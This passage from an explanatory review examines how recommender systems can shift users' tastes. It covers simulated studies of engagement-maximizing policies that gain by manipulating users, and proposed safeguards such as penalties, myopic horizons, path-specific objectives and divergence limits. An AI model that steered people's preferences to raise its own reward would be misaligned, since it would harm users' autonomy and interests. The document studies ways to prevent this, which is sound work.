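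Companies that track satisfaction can miss the difference between serving people better and making them easier to please. Sen describes someone who ranks everything the same way in two periods but gets more satisfaction from all of it in one of them. Suppose that last year a listener rated a service's old playlists 5 out of 10 and its new ones 4. This year the listener is easier to please and rates the old ones 8 and the new ones 7. If the service has replaced the old playlists with the new ones, satisfaction has risen from 5 to 7, even though the listener preferred the old playlists in both years. The company could detect this by asking people to rate both sets now.

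### Judging without a final standard

Carroll, Foote and colleagues suspect that no definitive rule exists, but they point out that people usually manage to help one another in acceptable ways without one. We can also judge clear cases without a rule. For example, we can condemn what the cult did to Elsa without knowing her true taste in music or whether she had one. Clear cases can also be evidence against a theory, as the preference adjustment machine is against the view that only total satisfaction matters. But our judgments about cases that seem clear can be wrong, because a long tradition can make a deprivation look natural to nearly everyone, including the people it harms.

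For less obvious cases, a judge can borrow Sen's dominance partial ordering, which ranks one life above another if it has more of something valuable and no less of anything else. If each life has more of something valuable than the other, the method leaves them unranked. By the same method, a judge could call one way of changing a taste better than another if it does better by at least one standard and no worse by the rest. Where the standards conflict, the judge can report which verdict follows from each.

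Agreement between tests is weaker evidence if they could all be wrong for the same reason. A preference produced by successful indoctrination could pass the tests of information, withdrawal and approval together, so passing all three would be little better evidence than passing one. The opinion of the random-feed group is better evidence, because the recommender cannot have produced it.

A judge can also ask whether every version of the person accepts the change. Pettigrew suggests that a nudge is legitimate if people judge it beneficial both before and after it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues extend this to whole policies. Their condition is that, for every outlook θ the person could come to have, the policy's expected total rating is at least as high as that of doing nothing:

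$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

This protects Bob, because his natural outlook rejects any exposure. It also leaves Diana on the couch, because her tired outlook rejects any nudge.

The result for the jazz listener depends on what the early ratings include. Suppose the listener first rates pop tracks at 8 and jazz tracks at 6, and later rates both at 8. For an evening of ten tracks, all pop initially scores 80 and an even mixture scores 70, so the listener would reject the mixture. But this listener had asked for variety, and if that is worth 12 points to them at both times, the mixture scores 82 at first and 92 later, against 80 for all pop. The listener would then accept the mixture at both times. An estimate based only on clicks could easily miss those 12 points.

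Unanimity has two weaknesses as a test. It lets any one outlook rule out a policy, even an outlook that manipulation produced, so if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, his objection could block a policy that would help him recover. It can also be too permissive. Sen's deprived person might accept their situation under every outlook they could realistically come to have, because none of those outlooks includes the idea of a better life.

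## Building a recommender that limits unwanted shifts

Any recommender a company releases will influence its users somehow, so the company has to act before there is agreement on which changes of taste are legitimate. It can choose some shifts that it trusts and train the recommender to stay close to them. Carroll and colleagues developed a method for this in 2022 and tested it on simulated users. The company infers users' preferences from its logs, simulates how they would change under a new policy, measures how far those changes depart from the trusted shifts, and subtracts that distance from the score the recommender is trained to maximize.

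### Learning from logs how preferences move

The method starts with a log of slates and choices from earlier recommenders. The company trains a neural network on these histories to predict each user's next choice. The network does not predict the choice directly. It produces a probability for each set of preferences the user might now have, and an assumed choice model, here the conditional logit, converts these into a prediction:

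$$P(x_{t+1}\mid s_{0:t+1},x_{0:t})=\sum_{u}P(x_{t+1}\mid u,s_{t+1})\,P(u\mid s_{0:t},x_{0:t})$$

The first factor in each term of the sum is the choice model, and the second is the probability of a taste, which the network learns to predict. Suppose the network gives a 70% probability to a taste that would lead the listener to pick jazz from the next slate 20% of the time, and a 30% probability to one that would lead them to pick it 60% of the time. The predicted chance of a jazz click is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 32%. Training adjusts the taste probabilities until the predictions match what users chose. Users' tastes change over the period the log covers, so the network can predict well only if it learns how they change.

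The trained network can then simulate users. The company gives it a real user's history, has the new policy produce a slate, samples a choice from the network's prediction, adds the slate and the choice to the history, and repeats. Many such runs give a range of forecasts for the user's preferences without testing the new recommender on real people.

A forecast that starts today would miss any changes that earlier recommenders had already caused in the user. Carroll and colleagues therefore train two more networks. The first estimates a user's initial preferences from their later choices. The second uses that estimate to predict how the same user would have changed if a different policy had served them from the first day. The penalty compares each simulated user with the same user on a random feed, so it depends on the second network.

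### Turning the distance into a training objective

In this model, the value of an item *x* to someone with preferences *u* is the product *uᵀx*. The distance used earlier to compare a policy with a trusted, or "safe", course of preferences is

$$D(u^{\pi},u^{\text{safe}})=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top}u_t^{\pi}-x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

where the *x* are the items the user chose under the policy. If the listener now values an evening's music at 8, and would have valued the same music at 5 after months on a random feed, the distance is 3.

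Carroll and colleagues use two safe courses, the user's initial preferences and the preferences they would have had on a random feed. They subtract both distances from the total value of the chosen items, with weights ν₁ and ν₂. (One of the paper's algorithm listings prints a plus sign where the penalty needs a minus.) Multiplying out gives

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,x_t^{\top}u_t^{\pi}+\nu_1\,x_t^{\top}u_0+\nu_2\,x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right]$$

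Penalizing the distances is therefore the same as scoring each chosen item three times, by the user's current preferences, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have had after a random feed. The experiments gave the three scores equal weight, which corresponds to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one third each. If ν₁ and ν₂ added up to more than 1, the objective would reward the system for serving items that users currently dislike.

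### Results with known users

The simulated log held 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, with 7,500 used for training and 2,500 for checking the predictions. As described earlier, users' tastes lay on a circle, and some tastes made users more predictable. Users began near 130°. A recommender could get the most engagement by moving them to 270°, but a random feed mostly moved them the other way.

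The researchers trained four recommenders, each choosing among six slates. Two were myopic, and two used reinforcement learning to maximize the long-run total. One of each pair had the penalty. At first, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and the researchers calculated preferences from the true rules for how those users changed. The table gives average totals over 1,000 trajectories. The combined score is the sum of the other three columns, apart from rounding.

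| Training | Value to users as they became | Value under initial preferences | Value under random-feed preferences | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-run with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Long-run training without the penalty produced the most engagement (the first column of figures) and the lowest combined score. The penalty raised the combined score from 6.33 to 16.05 and lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30% and left the system with less engagement than the ordinary myopic one, which few companies would accept without outside pressure.

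By contrast, the penalty raised the myopic system's engagement from 5.71 to 6.20. Taking the best item at each step does not give the best total over many steps, and scoring items partly by older preferences happened to produce a higher total. The researchers describe this version's behaviour as somewhat arbitrary, so the gain may not appear in other settings.

The last row also shows how the penalty affects users whose preferences have changed. The chosen items were worth 6.21 to users under their initial preferences but only 5.28 under their later ones, so the formula gives a distance from initial preferences of −0.93. The negative value means that the recommender was serving preferences its users had partly left behind.

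### Results when the company has to learn how users change

A real company does not know how its users change, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the long-run training with the learned networks in place of the simulated users. They also used the networks to estimate the scores, as a company would have to.

| Long-run policy | True combined score | Score estimated by the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
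| Trained on the true users, with penalty | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Trained on the networks | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained on the networks, with penalty | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalty worked almost as well when the recommender was trained only on the networks. The penalized recommender's true combined score was 15.52, and its engagement was 5.48, compared with 6.40 without the penalty.

The networks were much worse at measuring how far a harmful policy moved people. For the unpenalized policy trained on the true users, they estimated a distance from the random feed of 3.53, about two fifths of the true distance of 8.58. They correctly rated both penalized policies above both unpenalized ones but reversed the order of the two penalized ones. A company could use such estimates to reject a policy that shifts people a long way, but not to certify that a shift is small or to choose between two similar policies.

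Errors of this kind are hard to avoid because the networks learn from logs of people using older recommenders. If a new policy shifts users toward unfamiliar preferences, the logs contain few examples of them. The network that predicts what would have happened under another policy was generally less accurate than the other two, and Carroll and colleagues think this mismatch between the logs and the new policy's effects is part of the reason.

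### How much the simulation proves

The penalized systems were trained to maximize the combined score, so its jump to 16.05 shows that the optimization succeeded but is not independent evidence that users ended up better off. A stronger test would use a measure left out of training. On a music service, that could be listeners' ratings of a fixed set of tracks, or whether a group given a random feed say they would accept the change.

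The simulated users were also unusually easy to influence. They adopted tastes that they expected future slates to satisfy, and they expected those slates to exaggerate the current one. After a slate of 60% jazz and 40% pop, for example, they would expect 77% jazz. They also had to choose something every time, so they could not ignore the feed or leave. Carroll and colleagues say they designed the environment so that a long-run system would act on its incentive to change people. The results therefore show that the penalty can work when a system gains from manipulating users, but not how large the benefit would be on a real service.

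The networks also had the advantage of using the true choice model, including how consistently users with each taste choose. Estimates stayed close to the best possible ones when the model was somewhat wrong, but got worse as the error grew. A larger error on a real service could misdirect the penalty. For example, if listeners only became more consistent in their choices and the error made this look like a stronger taste for jazz, the service would be penalized for a shift that had not happened.

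The log also contained more examples of the random baseline than a real platform's log might. In half of it, the old policy showed the baseline's slate at least 80% of the time, so around 40% of all slates were examples of the baseline. By comparison, about 1% of the platform's monthly users had a random feed in the TipTop experiment.

There is still no evidence from real users. In 2024, Carroll, Foote and colleagues called this simulated study the closest procedure they knew of for learning how people's preferences change. In 2026, Kanwal and Tran listed learning such changes as a task that remains to be done. Neither publication reports testing the penalty on real users' data.

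### Keeping the recommender short-sighted

Myopic training is a simpler safeguard, since it requires no model of how tastes change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues explain that it helps in some cases because a system cannot learn a strategy that takes more steps than it is trained to consider, and because a shorter horizon leaves less time for the gains from changing someone to outweigh the initial losses. On the video site imagined earlier, chess gets 3 clicks in the first month and 0.6 a day after that, while comedy gets 0.3 a day throughout. Chess therefore gets more clicks in total only if the system looks more than 50 days ahead.

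They also prove a more general result for a simple case in which a person has two possible outlooks and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the best average reward is higher after the change than without it, a system with a long enough horizon that maximizes the person's ratings at each moment will always have an incentive to cause the change.

But a short horizon can also hide the harm an influence does. Clickbait gets immediate clicks but makes users trust later recommendations less. A system that optimizes only for immediate clicks will choose it, whereas one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. According to Carroll, Foote and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

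It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In a simulation by Krueger and others, each recommender learned only to predict the next click, but copies of the best performers periodically replaced the worst. Recommenders that made their users easier to predict could therefore spread, although none had been trained to look ahead. A company that tests several versions for a month and keeps the most engaging one may be selecting for long-run influence in the same way.

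### Removing the reward for changing people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose letting a system plan ahead while giving it no credit for what it gains by changing people. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate action could easily do harm there. Users' preferences are their main example in recommendation. The designer chooses a default action *ā* and forecasts the course **Z**ₐ̄ that the delicate part would take after it. The system then scores each action *a* by the utility

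$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}$$

This is the utility of taking *a* now and following the policy π afterwards, calculated as if preferences had followed their default course. It still includes the effects of *a* on everything else.

The paper illustrates path-specific objectives with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1 point. The short way is worth 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. Under the path-specific objective, the agent evaluates its route as if the person would stay on the path, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long way. If the person has already fallen in by accident, the agent takes the short way.

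A recommender trained this way would show comedy to the video site's user, because 90 days of chess would get only 9 clicks if the user's taste for chess stayed at its current level. If a friend then got the user interested in chess and the click rate rose to 60%, the recommender would switch to chess. This is an advantage over penalizing distance from initial preferences, because that penalty would still be measured from the user's old indifference to chess.

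Farquhar and colleagues suggest forecasting preferences by simulating a trusted policy such as a random feed, assuming a rule for how tastes usually develop, or holding the current taste fixed. They tested all three methods in a recommendation simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each method slowed the drift in users' preferences by a similar amount, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. The methods did not appreciably change how users' loyalty to the site developed. The researchers intended this because they considered it fair to win loyalty through good service.

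Preferences still drifted, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed users the same topics repeatedly. A path-specific objective removes an incentive to change people, but the system may still change them as a side effect. The objective is therefore safe only if undirected influence does little harm, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare something stable to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but warn that the content a person finds most interesting may also be what radicalizes them.

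Experiments also cannot measure these path-specific effects beyond a single step without further assumptions. A company would need to know how a listener would respond after a month of jazz if their taste had developed as it would have on the default feed. No listener can be in both situations, so the company has to rely on a simulation.

Two parts of the combined score used by Carroll and colleagues are similar to this approach, because they evaluate items using users' initial preferences and their random-feed preferences. But the score also gives a third of its weight to users' actual preferences, which determine what they choose. The penalty therefore weakens the incentive to change people but doesn't remove it.

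### Limiting the size and speed of influence

A company could also set a limit and allow any policy that stays within it. Kanwal and Tran define the divergence at time *t* as the distance *d* between a person's expected preferences θ under the policy π and under a baseline policy π₀. They then limit both the total and the divergence at each step:

$$\Delta_t=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),\qquad \sum_t \Delta_t\le B,\qquad \Delta_t\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{for every } t$$

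Suppose the jazz listener's induced shift is 0.10 after one month, 0.20 after two and 0.35 from the third month on. With a cap δ_max of 0.40 and a budget *B* of 1.5, the service complies for five months, as the total reaches 1.35. In the sixth month the total rises to 1.70 and exceeds the budget, although the listener's taste has not moved since the third. Because the sum counts a lasting change again in every period, it eventually exceeds any finite budget unless the baseline moves to match the listener's new taste.

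As written, the cap limits only the size of the divergence, although Kanwal and Tran intend it to limit the speed of change. A service could move the listener by 0.40 in one day and still comply. To limit speed, a designer would have to cap the difference between Δₜ and Δₜ₋₁.

Comparing expected preferences can also hide large effects. If a feed is equally likely to move a listener one unit towards jazz or one unit away from it, the expected taste equals the baseline and the divergence is zero. Measuring the distance from the baseline in each of many simulated runs, then averaging those distances, would reveal the effect.

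The proposal includes no experiments and leaves the designer to choose the distance, the limits and the baseline. Its main advantage is that a regulator or user could understand and debate a stated limit more easily than a weight in a training objective. Kanwal and Tran point out that the right baseline depends on the setting. For an educational system, it might be a human tutor, who is supposed to change the student.

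### Eight objectives and the reluctant poet

Carroll, Foote and colleagues used small examples with known preferences to compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. They found that each objective can either reward undesirable influence or be so restrictive that it often permits nothing.

| Objective | Preferences used to score the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to satisfy. |
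| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Nothing the earlier self wanted counts. |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | It can lock in old preferences. |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | It gives no credit for improving on the natural course, and can still push people off it. |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, but the system must leave their natural course unchanged | Often only inaction qualifies. |
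| Myopic reward | Those at each moment, one step at a time | Some influence pays immediately, and the system is less capable. |
| Privileged reward | One outlook that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that outlook. |
| ParetoUD | All outlooks the person could come to have | Often only inaction qualifies. |

ParetoUD builds on unambiguous desirability, which requires a policy to score at least as well as inaction under every outlook. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that no other passing policy beats under one outlook without scoring worse under another. If only inaction passes, the researchers suggest that the designer ask whether to build the system at all.

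Natural-shifts reward is an appealing compromise because it allows for people growing up and changing their minds. Carroll, Foote and colleagues place both the 2022 penalty and path-specific objectives close to it. But it can favor influence that a person would regret. Derek wants to be a poet, but he would hate the life if an AI assistant motivated him to take it up. Without the assistant, he would keep the ambition and never act on it, so the reward would still favor motivating him.

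The natural-shifts objective scores the assistant's actions by the preferences Derek would have had if the assistant had left him alone. Suppose that with those preferences he would rate each day as a poet at +10 and each ordinary day at 0. Making him a poet for 100 days then scores 1,000 and leaving him alone scores 0, so by this objective the assistant should push him into poetry. Suppose the push then shifts his preferences away from their natural course, and he rates each day as a poet at −10. The score stays at 1,000 because it still uses the ratings he would have given if left alone.

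A music service could do the same to someone who admires opera but never plays it. If their natural self would approve of an opera every evening, the service would get the highest possible score for playing one each night, even as the real listener grew to dread it. A designer can guard against this by also counting what the person wants now, as the combined score does, or by setting a minimum for current satisfaction. Either safeguard again gives the system some reward for making people easier to please.

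### How the safeguards hold back discovery

Suppose a listener values a pop record at 1.5 and thinks a jazz record is worth 1, when in fact they would enjoy it at 2. The service plays them some instrumental jazz and they find this out. On a random feed, they would have reached an estimate of only 1.3 by now. With the equal weights that Carroll and colleagues used, the two records score as follows:

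| Record | Listener now | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Pop | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The service should therefore go back to pop, although the listener now knows that they prefer jazz. Jazz scores higher than pop only once the random-feed estimate passes 1.5, so the penalty delays the benefit of the discovery until a random feed would have produced most of it. A manipulated rise from 1 to 2 would get the same score.

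The alternatives limit discovery in different ways. A myopic system has no incentive to play a record whose main benefit is what the listener learns from it. A path-specific system that holds the listener's current estimates fixed has no such incentive either, though both systems will play jazz once the listener has come to like it in some other way. Under a cumulative limit, a lasting discovery uses up the allowed shift. Unambiguous desirability rules out the discovery if the listener who still believes that jazz is worth 1 would reject it.

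A designer using a path-specific objective could try to treat a user's true taste as delicate and their knowledge of it as fair to influence. The system would then be rewarded for helping users discover what they like, but not for changing it. But clicks reflect what users think they like, so click data cannot separate true taste from beliefs about it. Those beliefs are also easy to manipulate, for example when a provider pairs an overrated good with an underrated one. As a partial safeguard, Kanwal and Tran propose requiring that using the system not be expected to increase a user's factual errors.

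### Exposure that breaks up habitual combinations

Della Lena and colleagues instead ask which experiences teach people most about their own tastes. In their model, a provider can speed up this learning using only a record of what the person has already consumed. It does not need to infer the person's preferences, so it needs no choice model.

Take again the listener who has heard nine jazz records with singing, one instrumental jazz record and one song without jazz. Counting how often each attribute appeared, and how often they appeared together, gives the matrix

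$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}10&9\\9&10\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has eigenvalues 19 and 1. The first measures how much the listener has learned about jazz and singing in combination, and the second measures how much they have learned about the difference between them. The ratio of the eigenvalues, called the condition number, shows how lopsided the listener's experience is. Another jazz record with singing raises the ratio from 19 to 21. Adding one instrumental jazz record and one non-jazz song instead lowers it from 19 to 10 and halves the variance of the estimated difference.

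Della Lena and colleagues prove that, among bundles of equal size, the fastest single step towards learning one's tastes adds information where past experience has given least. In this example, that would be a record with more jazz than usual and less singing. A service cannot play a negative amount of singing, so they suggest that recommenders approximate the ideal by favouring items that have rarely appeared alongside the rest. The provider has to recalculate after each step because the least explored combination changes. People learn all their tastes in the long run only if their experiences keep adding information about every attribute.

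A music service could reserve one track in twenty for this purpose. It could also use such a feed instead of a random one as the baseline for its penalty. If listeners on that feed had already found out that jazz is worth 2 to them, the jazz record in the example would score 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, and the service would play it. The penalty would still apply to a taste that appeared only under the service's recommender.

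The term for initial preferences would remain a problem. If jazz were worth 1.6 to the listener, it would score 1.6 + 1 + 1.6 = 4.2 against 4.5 for pop, so it would always rank below pop even though the listener prefers it. A designer who wants to allow modest discoveries should reduce the weight on initial preferences as evidence about the listener accumulates.

Varied exposure can itself change tastes if they are less fixed than the model assumes. Under the mere exposure rule, each unfamiliar record pulls the listener's taste slightly towards itself, so there is reason to choose a few informative records over a long run of similar ones. Della Lena and colleagues offer a theory and simulated examples, but they do not test their approach with listeners or in combination with any penalty. A provider that profits from habit may also have little reason to adopt it. The researchers conclude that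 effective regulation may have to address what platforms expose people to, as well as prices and market shares.
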